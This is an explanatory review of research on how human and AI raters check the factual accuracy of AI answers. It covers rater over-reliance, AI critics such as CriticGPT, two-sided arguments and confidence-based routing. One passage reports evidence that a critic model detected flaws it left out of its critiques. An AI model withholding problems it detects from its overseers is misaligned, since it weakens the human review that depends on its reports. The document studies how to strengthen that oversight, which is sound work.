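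Answering the questions you know and copying the model on the rest can produce a large gain. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions. If they guess the others, they score 55%, close to the 57% that the unaided participants averaged on MMLU. If they instead copy a model that is right 65% of the time, whether or not they know the answer, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. They beat the model by 14 points without evaluating anything it wrote. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they score 97%, a gain of only two points. There is no gain if the model already answers correctly every question the person knows.

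The message counts are inconclusive, because people ask more about questions they find hard, and they would get more of those wrong even if the conversation helped. The explanation also doesn't cover the reading task, where participants had no prior knowledge of the stories and the number of messages made no difference. People may have contributed reading skill on that task.

A more direct test removes the prior knowledge. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people recruited online four difficult two-choice questions each and let them chat with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly. People who used only the chat were right 69% of the time, significantly below the model's 75%. A second group, which also saw the model's arguments for both answers, was right 73% of the time.

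Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants answered it correctly. In 20 of those cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40 others, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, worked out the answer from its separate replies, or both. Noticing contradictions won't help when a model is consistently wrong.

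### An experiment with 20 minutes of research per question

These participants had no outside sources and spent about seven minutes on each question. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people access to outside sources and more time. They hired 106 freelancers in Britain through Upwork, who had all completed a short version of the task. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-choice questions, 12 each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Specialists wrote or checked the questions, and the team reworded the law and surgery questions so that searching for the text wouldn't bring up the original.

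For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then saw an answer with reasoning from a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and updated their estimate. They knew its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on exactly 75% of the questions in each subject. The participants then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, recording their screens and avoiding AI tools, and gave a final estimate. They earned $17.50 per question.

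Half of them also received research guidance, a list of six AI-written questions, each with a priority. One Lojban item was to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The guidance gave high priority to looking up the two candidate words for "cry" and low priority to idioms that might affect the translation.

| Rater | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
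| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 alone | 75% | – |
| AI answer, then search | 74% | 4 points |
| AI answer and research guidance, then search | 73% | 6 points |
| Search alone (10 people, recruited separately) | 73% | 12 points |

The guidance made no significant difference. Among the first 67 people to finish, those who received it scored slightly lower (72% against 74%). For the other 39, the team added a $15 bonus per correct answer and changed the instructions, and the disadvantage disappeared. The guidance was mediocre. On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to steer a non-expert towards the right answer.

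Sixteen hours of research per person therefore produced ratings about as accurate as accepting every answer from the model. The participants did learn something, since their confidence in the model's answer rose less after research when it was wrong than when it was right, but it rose in both cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. In their written explanations, participants often treated a lack of contrary evidence as support. One participant, who found nothing that disputed the AI's wrong answer to a medical question, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

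If people had weighed the evidence correctly, their confidence in wrong answers should have fallen on average, so something went wrong. Confirmation bias is one plausible cause. Another is that GPT-4 may have failed on exactly those questions where the evidence that is easiest to find points to the wrong answer, which could mislead a non-expert even without seeing GPT-4's answer. A randomised group that researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

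The closest evidence comes from the ten people who searched without AI help. On average they scored about the same as the 106 people who saw the AI's answer, but their scores varied far more. Two got 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that hiding the answer produces better raters, but the result suggests that seeing it moves both good and bad researchers towards the model's own accuracy. A developer could easily test this by asking raters for a verdict before showing them the model's answer.

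Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to two-choice questions and the simple procedures they tested. They note that the bias might be weaker with expert raters or easier claims. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would be right more often and might write better research guidance.

### Which claims can a search settle?

The participants who found nothing against the AI's answer weren't wrong to count that as evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the search was to expose a mistake. Let $d$ be the chance that a search would turn up a clear contradiction if the answer were wrong, and assume that it never does so when the answer is right. After a search that finds no contradiction,

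$$\text{odds that the answer is right} = \frac{\text{odds before the search}}{1-d}$$

If a model is right 75% of the time, the odds that its answer is correct start at 3 to 1. How much a search that finds no error raises those odds depends on $d$, the chance that the search would expose a wrong answer. If $d$ is 0.9, the odds rise to 30 to 1, or 97%. If $d$ is 0.2, they rise only to 3.75 to 1, or 79%, though the two searches can feel the same to the rater.

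Documented dates have a high $d$. Wineburg and McGrew describe a Virginia school textbook which stated that two black battalions fought for the Confederacy under General Stonewall Jackson. Its author had done her research online, using sources that included the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a heritage group. Suppose an AI defends the textbook by claiming that Jackson was still in command when the Confederacy issued its order on drafting black soldiers. A rater can check this by looking up two dates. Jackson died on 10 May 1863, and the order, General Orders No. 14, was issued over 22 months later, on 23 March 1865. Many independent sources give both dates, and even people who disagree about the war accept them. If the AI had either date wrong, almost any search would reveal it.

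The textbook's own claim is a little harder to check. The dates rule out a battalion raised under that order, but not an unofficial one. To reject an unofficial battalion too, a rater has to rely on historians who know that the surviving records contain no evidence of one.

When one document contains the answer, raters mostly need to find the right passage, and software can help with that. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a reference text. With a tool that retrieved relevant passages, they were about as accurate as with the full document, and faster. With an AI's explanation of whether the text supported the answer, they were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and became less accurate. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment with 208 crowd raters, varied both explanations and access to evidence. According to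 the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase over-reliance there, and people often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. The two experiments' results differ on how much harm explanations do, but both support letting raters see the source text.

Specialist inferences have a much lower $d$, because no single page contains the answer. One of the freelancers who wrongly sided with GPT-4 was working on a question about the hearsay rule, which generally bars using out-of-court statements to prove what they assert. The freelancer decided the evidence was admissible because it seemed to meet several exceptions, and saw no argument for the other option.

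A made-up American case shows how this can happen. An hour after a robbery, the victim, still shaking, tells a police officer investigating it, "It was my neighbour." The victim never testifies, and the defence has had no chance to question them. The prosecutor wants the officer to repeat the statement at the neighbour's criminal trial, and an AI says the court should allow it.

A rater who looks up hearsay will soon find an exception for statements people make under the stress of a startling event. The victim was shaking, so the exception seems to fit, and every page about it appears to support the AI. But the US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Courts apply that right to statements that police collect mainly to establish what happened in a past crime, so the victim's statement should stay out of evidence even if the hearsay exception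 applies.

The rater could find and understand a page on each rule, but would struggle to see that the second rule matters, since neither the question nor the AI's answer mentions confrontation. Reading more about hearsay exceptions would mostly turn up more apparent support for the wrong answer, but a lawyer who knows criminal evidence would probably ask early whether the victim was going to testify.

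## Do AI-written critiques help raters find factual errors?

Suppose a second AI gives the rater in the hearsay example a note: "The victim isn't testifying, and the police took this statement to investigate a past crime, so the right of confrontation keeps it out." The rater can now look up one rule and see whether it fits the facts, instead of surveying the law of evidence. Checking whether an objection is right is often much easier than checking whether the answer is right.

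An AI-written critique doesn't make factual errors easier to find if the rater can't check the critique either. An AI can criticize a correct answer as fluently as a wrong one, citing a rule that doesn't apply, and a rater who believes the critique will reject the correct answer.

### One false claim in ten

Suppose an answer has ten claims, one of them false. An AI critic flags the false claim with probability 0.8 and each true claim with probability 0.1. On average it raises 0.8 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.7 flags, so the rater checks 1.7 claims instead of ten. But only 0.8 / 1.7 = 47% of the flags mark the false claim.

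| What the rater does | False claim caught | True claims rejected | Wrong verdicts per answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts all ten claims | 0% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Believes every flag | 80% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Checks only the flags, right 75% of the time | 60% | 2.5% | 0.6 |
| Checks only the flags, always right | 80% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Checks all ten claims without a critic, right 75% of the time | 75% | 25% | 2.5 |

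A rater who can't check the flags and believes them all gets slightly more verdicts wrong than one who ignores the critic and accepts every claim. The 75% rater gains a lot, mainly because they check only the flagged claims and so reject fewer true ones by mistake. But they catch fewer false claims than they would by checking all ten.

A rater needs to judge only 53% of the flags correctly to do better than accepting everything. But people may be worse at judging flagged claims than other claims, because the critic has argued against each flagged one.

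Believing every flag looks better as a training signal. For single claims, $J$ is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, compared with zero for accepting everything. Much of that advantage disappears if the rater rejects the whole answer whenever any claim is flagged. An answer with ten true claims is then accepted only 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time, and an answer with nine true claims and one false one is accepted 8% of the time, so $J$ falls to 0.27.

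### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early test with people in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticise summaries of some aspect of a text. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and a model criticised it for not mentioning that the setting was a video game.

Raters listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, with or without eight AI critiques that they could copy, edit or ignore. Those with critiques listed about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found fault with 78% of the AI-written summaries, compared with 54% for unaided raters.

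To test whether raters were simply accepting bad critiques, the researchers had writers produce summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Unaided raters found 27% of the planted flaws, and raters with critiques found 45%. The writers judged 73% of the unaided raters' criticisms valid, compared with 71% of the assisted raters'. The assisted raters made more criticisms, so they also made more invalid ones. The published figures imply that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, while valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96.

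These results show that critiques can direct a rater's attention. They provide little evidence about raters who lack knowledge, because every rater had the source text and could have done the task without critiques. Most of the AI critiques pointed out missing material, and raters found modestly more inaccuracies with them.

Critiques can help raters only with the flaws they mention, and a model may detect a flaw without mentioning it. Saunders and colleagues tested for this by training the model that wrote the critiques to also give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had any flaw. They then compared two ways of choosing between a pair of the model's summaries. One used its verdicts, and the other used people's judgements of how serious each criticism in its critiques was. Choosing by verdict gave better summaries, which suggests that the model was detecting problems that its critiques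 left out. The gap was about as large in big models as in small ones.

It is hard to know how much this gap matters for factual claims. It also appeared on a logic puzzle, but was reversed on addition and reading-comprehension questions. Saunders and colleagues point out that the yes-or-no verdict might also depend on style, such as the habits of a writer whose summaries are often poor. In that case, there would be no unstated flaw for a critique to reveal.

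### CriticGPT and computer code

OpenAI's best-known critic model, CriticGPT, reviewed computer code, so its results apply only loosely to factual claims. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was trained. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and then rated critiques of the altered programs. Because they had planted the bugs, they knew what a good critique should mention.

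One published example shows why checking an objection can be easier than finding it. A program was meant to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether a file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name could pass this check, as "/safedir2" would. Someone who has never programmed can follow this objection but would probably never have found the problem. CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading and wrote that this might create security weaknesses. McAleese and colleagues say CriticGPT overstated the issues other than the folder check, but a non-programmer would find that harder to judge.

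The researchers tested the critic on planted bugs and on natural bugs that raters had already caught in ChatGPT's ordinary output. The natural bugs were less severe and easier for people to find. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in the programming language also wrote critiques for comparison, typically spending about 50 minutes on each.

CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred the AI critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to an unaided person's 63% of the time. They preferred the critiques of a person working with CriticGPT to an unaided person's 60% of the time.

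Contractors who worked with CriticGPT started from its comments, often deleting some but less often adding their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques by people working alone. So the contractors mostly filtered CriticGPT's comments, which they could do because they knew the subject and could run the code and look things up.

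Longer critiques caught more bugs but invented more too. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance but didn't know which setting would produce the best ratings for training. They also warn that a critic can introduce consistent new biases, which could happen if every rater sees the same invented objection.

The part of the study closest to ordinary factual rating used ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem in one, people who reviewed the answer again with the critique lowered its rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, second raters rated "flawless" answers similarly poor only 6% of the time.

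This comparison probably overstates how much the critiques helped raters find errors, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Without reference labels, we also can't tell how many raters accepted problems that CriticGPT made up.

An experiment in the paper's appendix measured rating accuracy directly. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct. They couldn't run the code, but they could read an AI critique of each solution. The critiques made no significant difference to their accuracy. The researchers needed many attempts to generate solutions this hard to judge, and a single critique usually failed to spot the bug. The experiment used an early version of the critic, so a current one might do better. Still, the result suggests that a critic that finds many errors may not make raters more accurate on the hardest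 cases.

OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use and put more weight on avoiding false alarms. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) argue that people will bypass a reviewer that raises too many. They score a flag by its expected value:

$$pB - c - (1-p)F$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the flag is correct, $B$ the benefit of catching the error, $c$ the effort of checking the flag, and $F$ the harm from a false alarm. In the ten-claim example, $p$ is 0.47. If $F$ is twice $c$, a flag is worth raising only when $B$ is more than about 4.4 times $c$.

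For automatic checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes. They found their code reviewer caught more serious bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole code base and run programs. A critic of factual answers would probably benefit similarly from search tools.

### Explanations, passages and two-sided arguments

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested AI help on factual claims. They recruited 80 crowd raters and gave each of them 20 claims, half true and half false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia with the aim of fooling readers. The raters worked in five groups of 16:

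- One group saw only the claim.
- One saw ten passages that software had retrieved from Wikipedia.
- One saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which had read the passages and gave a verdict with reasons.
- One saw a two-sided explanation, in which GPT-3.5 argued that the claim was true and, separately, that it was false.
- One saw both the passages and the one-sided explanation.

Raters who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and explanations to 74%. Raters took about one minute per claim with explanations, compared with two and a half with passages. But GPT-3.5's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so raters who read its explanations did slightly worse than if they had copied its verdicts.

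The averages also hide what happened when the explanation was wrong:

| What the rater saw | Accuracy when the AI explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

(For groups that didn't see the one-sided explanation, the columns show their accuracy on the same claims.)

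People did 14 points worse with a wrong explanation than with no help, so they clearly relied on the explanations too much. Adding the passages didn't reliably fix this. But with 16 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from combining explanations and passages.

The argument against the claim in a two-sided explanation is a kind of critique, except that the AI has to write it even when the claim is true. Accuracy was 21 points higher with two-sided explanations than with one-sided ones when the AI's verdict was wrong, but 14 points lower when it was right. With those differences, two-sided explanations would improve overall accuracy only if the AI's verdicts were right less than 60% of the time. With a stronger model, showing raters opposing arguments instead of its verdict could easily make them less accurate overall.

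Two of the claims show when a bad argument is easy or hard to spot without outside knowledge. One correctly stated that a single spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. GPT-3.5's argument against it objected that Neptune has 14 moons. A rater can reject this objection without knowing any astronomy, because 14 is more than 13. The other claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. GPT-3.5's argument for the claim repeated this, while its argument against correctly said he was fifth. A reader with only the two arguments had no good way to tell which number was right.

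Recchia and colleagues found a similar pattern in their GPT-3.5 chat experiment. Seeing arguments for both answers made people more accurate on questions that the model had got wrong, but it didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical of the model's answers in general. People typically multiplied their odds on the model's answer by about three during the experiment if they saw the arguments, and by about five if they didn't.

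These results again favour showing raters the sources rather than an AI's verdict and its reasons. Jain and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion after testing ten forms of AI help.

### Newer critics, but few trials with factual answers

The AI systems in these experiments are far weaker than current ones. Trials from 2025 and 2026 where people rate factual answers with and without an AI critique are hard to find, and the most similar ones use material other than factual answers.

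In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates, most of them experienced data annotators, answer mathematics and English reading questions from Chinese exams. The participants chose an answer after reading either two AI solutions alone or the solutions and two AI critiques of them. The same model wrote the solutions and the critiques.

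| Questions and model | Solutions only | Solutions and critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53% | 56% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 69% | 70% |
| Reading, smaller model | 59% | 67% |
| Reading, larger model | 67% | 64% |

In the paper, critiques added little in three of the four cases, and they helped less when they came from the stronger model. The paper still presents its results as encouraging, partly because people with critiques usually did better than the AI critics. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that a single critique provides most of the benefit of a debate when AI judges assess code and logic problems.

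For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were omissions, which Litvak had created by deleting information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake.

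Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also add up when several critics' flags are combined. If three critics like the one in the ten-claim example made independent errors, together they would catch the false claim 99% of the time. But they would flag an average of 3.4 claims per answer, and only 29% of those claims would be false.

Current AI critics may invent less than that example assumes. In the *Nature* review study, scientists accepted 82–86% of the AI reviewers' criticisms. *Sem-Detect* (2026) reports 0.32 invented claims per human-written peer review and between 0.03 and 0.17 per AI-written one, depending on the model. However, an AI judge checked the claims, and AI reviews may contain fewer specific statements that could be false. People still noticed mistakes in a trial of AI reviews at a major AI conference, described in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). Recurring complaints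 in survey responses included nitpicking and misreadings of the papers.

If a critic makes a mistake, even a rater with relevant expertise may miss it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge of teaching videos and asked experts to verify it. The experts disputed 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They also revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

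If a rater of factual answers checked flags this well, dismissing 44% of the mistaken flags and 10% of the correct ones, they would get about 0.8 verdicts wrong per answer in the ten-claim example, fewer than someone who accepted every claim. But if only one claim in a hundred were false, the same critic would raise 10.7 flags per hundred claims, and only 7% of them would be correct. The rater would then get about 5.8 verdicts wrong per hundred claims, compared with one for someone who accepted every claim.

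## When should AI and human ratings be combined?

If 99% of a model's claims are true, people who re-check all of them will mostly replace right ratings with wrong ones. A developer could instead let an AI rate most claims and give people only those they are likely to rate better than the AI. But it is hard to find those claims without already knowing the answers.

### AI raters that search the web

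An AI rater that works from memory repeats whatever it has misremembered, so developers gave AI raters a search engine. Wei and colleagues published an influential early design, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), in 2024. SAFE works much like the AI checker in the Google DeepMind study, but it takes two more steps before searching. It rewrites each claim to make sense on its own, such as by replacing "she" with a name, and drops claims irrelevant to the question. Wei and colleagues reported that SAFE sometimes outperformed non-expert human raters.

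Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how much this kind of checking improves AI ratings. They had a small OpenAI model write pairs of long factual answers and inserted errors into one answer of each pair, so they knew which was better. GPT-4o picked the better answer 63% of the time when simply asked to choose, and 81% of the time with a fact-checking tool modelled on SAFE.

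However, GPT-4o reached 78% without searching when given a longer prompt, which included an instruction to write its own answer first. Adding the tool to that set-up raised the figure only to 80%, so a better prompt could have supplied most of the improvement. Three human non-experts who rated the same pairs were right about 77% of the time when they chose a winner, and they declared a tie on 18% of pairs.

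The tools helped far more with code, because the rater could run the programs, a fairly direct test of whether they work. On hard programming problems, GPT-4o with the longer prompt preferred the correct solution only 38% of the time, possibly because a related model had written the wrong ones. With tools, it did so 72% of the time. When the AI searches the web instead, it still has to judge the pages it finds. Findeis and colleagues point out that their system doesn't separately verify those pages, so one that repeats a falsehood could mislead it much as it would a person.

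### Testing whether an AI can replace a human rater

A developer usually has no answer key for their own task, so they can't measure directly whether an AI rates it better than people do. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that needs as few as three human raters and 50 to 100 items. It checks whether the AI agrees with the group about as well as the group's own members do.

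Suppose three people and an AI each rate 100 claims as true or false. The test first sets one person aside, say Ana, and compares her verdicts and the AI's with those of the other two. Ana and the AI agree on 80 claims, which count as ties. On the other 20, the remaining raters both side with Ana eight times, both side with the AI seven times, and split five times. The AI therefore does at least as well as Ana on 80 + 7 + 5 = 92 claims, and Ana does at least as well as the AI on 93. The AI beats Ana if

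$$\rho_{\text{AI}} > \rho_{\text{Ana}} - \varepsilon$$

by a statistically significant margin. Here $\rho_{\text{AI}}$ is 0.92 and $\rho_{\text{Ana}}$ is 0.93, while $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd raters, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. With crowd raters, the AI needs to clear 0.83, and 0.92 is far enough above that to count. The test then repeats the comparison with each of the other people set aside, corrects for having run several comparisons, and passes the AI if it beats at least half of them.

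An AI can therefore pass while agreeing with the group slightly less than its members do. This allowance is largest for experts because they cost the most, which makes sense for a research budget. A developer who hires experts because mistakes would be serious should probably choose a smaller allowance.

Across six models from 2024 and several prompting methods, at least one combination passed on nine of the ten datasets. Success depended on what the raters were judging. On summaries that experts had rated, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and consistency. Consistency is the quality closest to factual accuracy, since it concerns whether a summary sticks to the facts of its source.

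*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea for crowd work, where different people usually rate different items. It repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item and replaces one with the AI's. The AI passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. Across 18 newer models and 20 datasets, the AI passed in 71 of 201 pairings, or 95 with the best prompt for each. One set of images had independent correct labels. On that set, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

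Both tests give an AI a higher score for agreeing with people. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "true" and "false", an AI that always gives the raters' majority verdict gets the best possible score. The tests therefore can't certify an AI that is right where most of the raters are wrong.

They also produce a single result for a whole task, but an AI that fails overall may be good enough on the claims it rates with high confidence. Human help may also be needed on the other claims, even when the AI passes.

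### Sending people the claims the AI is unsure about

Confidence-based routing keeps the AI's rating when the AI is confident and sends the rest of the claims to human raters. Jain and colleagues tested it on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Their AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro they trained on fact-checks written by people.

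The AI checked each sentence 50 times. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, which left about 33 per sentence, and used the most common verdict as the AI's rating. They measured its confidence as the share of the remaining attempts that gave that verdict. If the AI judged a sentence accurate in 20 of 33 attempts, its rating was "accurate" with 61% confidence. This measure worked fairly well, since the AI was right more often when more of its attempts agreed.

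The AI matched the reference labels on 87.7% of sentences. The 475 crowd raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, and a majority vote among the five or six ratings per sentence was right 80.6%. The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, which is still below the AI. If five such raters made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, so many of their mistakes were probably on the same sentences.

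Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's rating wherever its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority for the other 280 sentences. The gain from routing is

$$\text{gain} = s\,(h-a)$$

where $s$ is the share of claims that people receive, $h$ is their accuracy on those claims, and $a$ is the AI's accuracy on the same claims. People were right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences and the AI on 60.5%. The gain is therefore 280/1,918 × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points, which lifts the total from 87.7% to 89.3%. That amounts to roughly 30 more correct ratings.

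These figures also imply that the AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, and that the human majority would have been right on about 82% of them. Routing worked because the AI's accuracy was more than 30 points lower on the doubtful sentences, while the human majority's was only 11 points lower.

The researchers picked the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the 1.6-point gain is probably a slight overestimate. A range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone, so the whole gain is unlikely to have come from a lucky choice.

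### What to show people about the doubtful claims

The AI did worse than people on these 280 sentences, so its help could easily have made people less accurate. To test this, Jain and colleagues ran ten experiments with about 72 people in each. One group worked unaided, and the other nine saw different parts of the AI's output.

They measured two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is how much less accurate AI-assisted raters are than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong. Under-reliance is how often assisted raters are wrong on sentences the AI got right.

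| What the rater saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two AI cases for opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

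(The 45% is not in the paper but follows from the other figures in its row.)

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts reduced under-reliance the most, cutting their errors on sentences the AI got right from 29% to 14%. But raters did about 16 points worse on sentences the AI got wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Si and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with GPT-3.5's explanations. Showing only a verdict and a confidence score also caused over-reliance.

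Search results with quotations were the only help that improved people's ratings when the AI was right without worsening them when it was wrong. This is probably because an AI can find the right passage and misread it, while a rater who sees only the passage may still read it correctly. The AI's selection of evidence seems to have mattered, because raters who got unfiltered search results spent the longest on each sentence and did no better than unaided raters.

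Assisted raters relied too much on the AI even though they were all told that it could be wrong. In a separate test, Jain and colleagues doubled the hourly pay of people who got at least 80% of their ratings right. This raised the accuracy of unaided raters from 61% to 67% on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but raters who saw the AI's verdicts and reasoning still relied on them too much.

The two opposing cases were a simple form of debate, with one turn each and no replies. They didn't help raters when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong, so raters may have ignored the cases. Jain and colleagues note that the model wasn't trained to argue an assigned side, and that the two cases contained twice as much text as the next longest form of help. A debate between trained debaters who answer each other could have quite different results.

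The best kind of help for raters depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same on easier claims, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdicts would work better than showing them quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But above about 76%, the AI alone would do better than individual raters with either kind of help, so there are almost no claims for which a developer should show people the verdicts. Quotations are the better choice for claims the AI often gets wrong, and the AI can rate the others by itself.

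### Practice may matter more than assistance

Jain and colleagues next collected enough quotation-assisted ratings for a majority vote. The vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. This cut the number of wrong ratings from about 236 with the AI alone to 167.

Some of the improvement probably came from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, nearly the same as the 75.1% that individuals had scored with quotations.

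By then, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Routing to unaided raters gave a total of 90.3%, and routing to raters with quotations gave 90.5%. Showing individuals the complete AI output, including verdicts and confidence scores, now lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, four points below unaided raters.

With practised raters, routing still beat the AI alone. A developer with a limited budget should probably train raters before building them an assistant, and should retest any assistant once the raters have improved.

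### A weaker result across several domains

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a much wider range of questions. The team included Rishub Jain, who also co-wrote the Google DeepMind study. They assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long documents and detecting deception. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and gave a confidence level. At least three people also answered each item, from a group of more than 420 recruited online.

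They excluded SimpleQA Verified, a collection of short factual questions, because the model got 98.3% of it right. They used 40% of the remaining items to adjust the confidence scores and choose thresholds, and measured accuracy on the other 952. This was a stricter test than the 2025 one, which used the same sentences to make these choices and to measure accuracy.

The AI was right on 68.9% of the 952 items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best method for routing items between them scored 69.3%, which is 0.4 points better than the AI alone, or about four more correct answers. The study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small, so it can't rule out either a small gain or no gain.

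People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of items, so perfect routing could have raised accuracy about nine percentage points above the AI's alone. The actual method achieved roughly a twentieth of that gain. Xu and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the AI's confidence scores, which were often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the deception tasks, the scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

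Human accuracy was also a problem. On the 122 test items from the low-confidence group, the AI's accuracy fell sharply to 37.7%, but the human majority was right on only 35.2%. So $h-a$ was slightly negative, and sending all of these items to people would have lowered overall accuracy. Choosing correctly between the human majority and the AI on each item would have given 53.3%, but the confidence scores weren't good enough for that.

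The factual questions were an exception. On 180 test questions that needed a web search, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. That is almost the same gain as in the 2025 study, but it comes from only three questions. People did well when one search could find the answer, while the AI was better at combining several facts. A developer might do better by routing questions by type as well as by the AI's confidence.

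Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence items, each with an explanation. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's. The gain was 17 points where the AI was right and a statistically insignificant five points where it was wrong. So people mostly adopted correct suggestions and seldom corrected the AI's mistakes.

On the 20 factual search questions in this group, individual accuracy rose from 32% to 37% when people saw the suggestions, but the majority vote fell from nine correct answers to six, the same score as the AI. Twenty questions are too few to prove much, but giving every rater the same help may lead them to make the same mistakes.

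### Where to draw the line

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) worked out which claims to send to people by measuring how people respond to an AI's estimate. They gave 1,501 Americans 30 statements each, based on Wikipedia, and showed them GPT-4o's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. The economists had adjusted the estimates so that about 70% of the statements rated at 70% were true. Participants could search the web, which GPT-4o could not, and earned more for accurate answers.

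If the AI's estimate is $x$, accepting its verdict gives an accuracy of $x$ or $1-x$, whichever is larger. Let $V(x)$ be the accuracy of people who see that estimate and then decide for themselves. The developer should keep the AI's verdict whenever

$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI's verdict | Accuracy of people who see the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
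| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The lines cross at estimates of about 33% and 69%, and people should decide only the cases in between.

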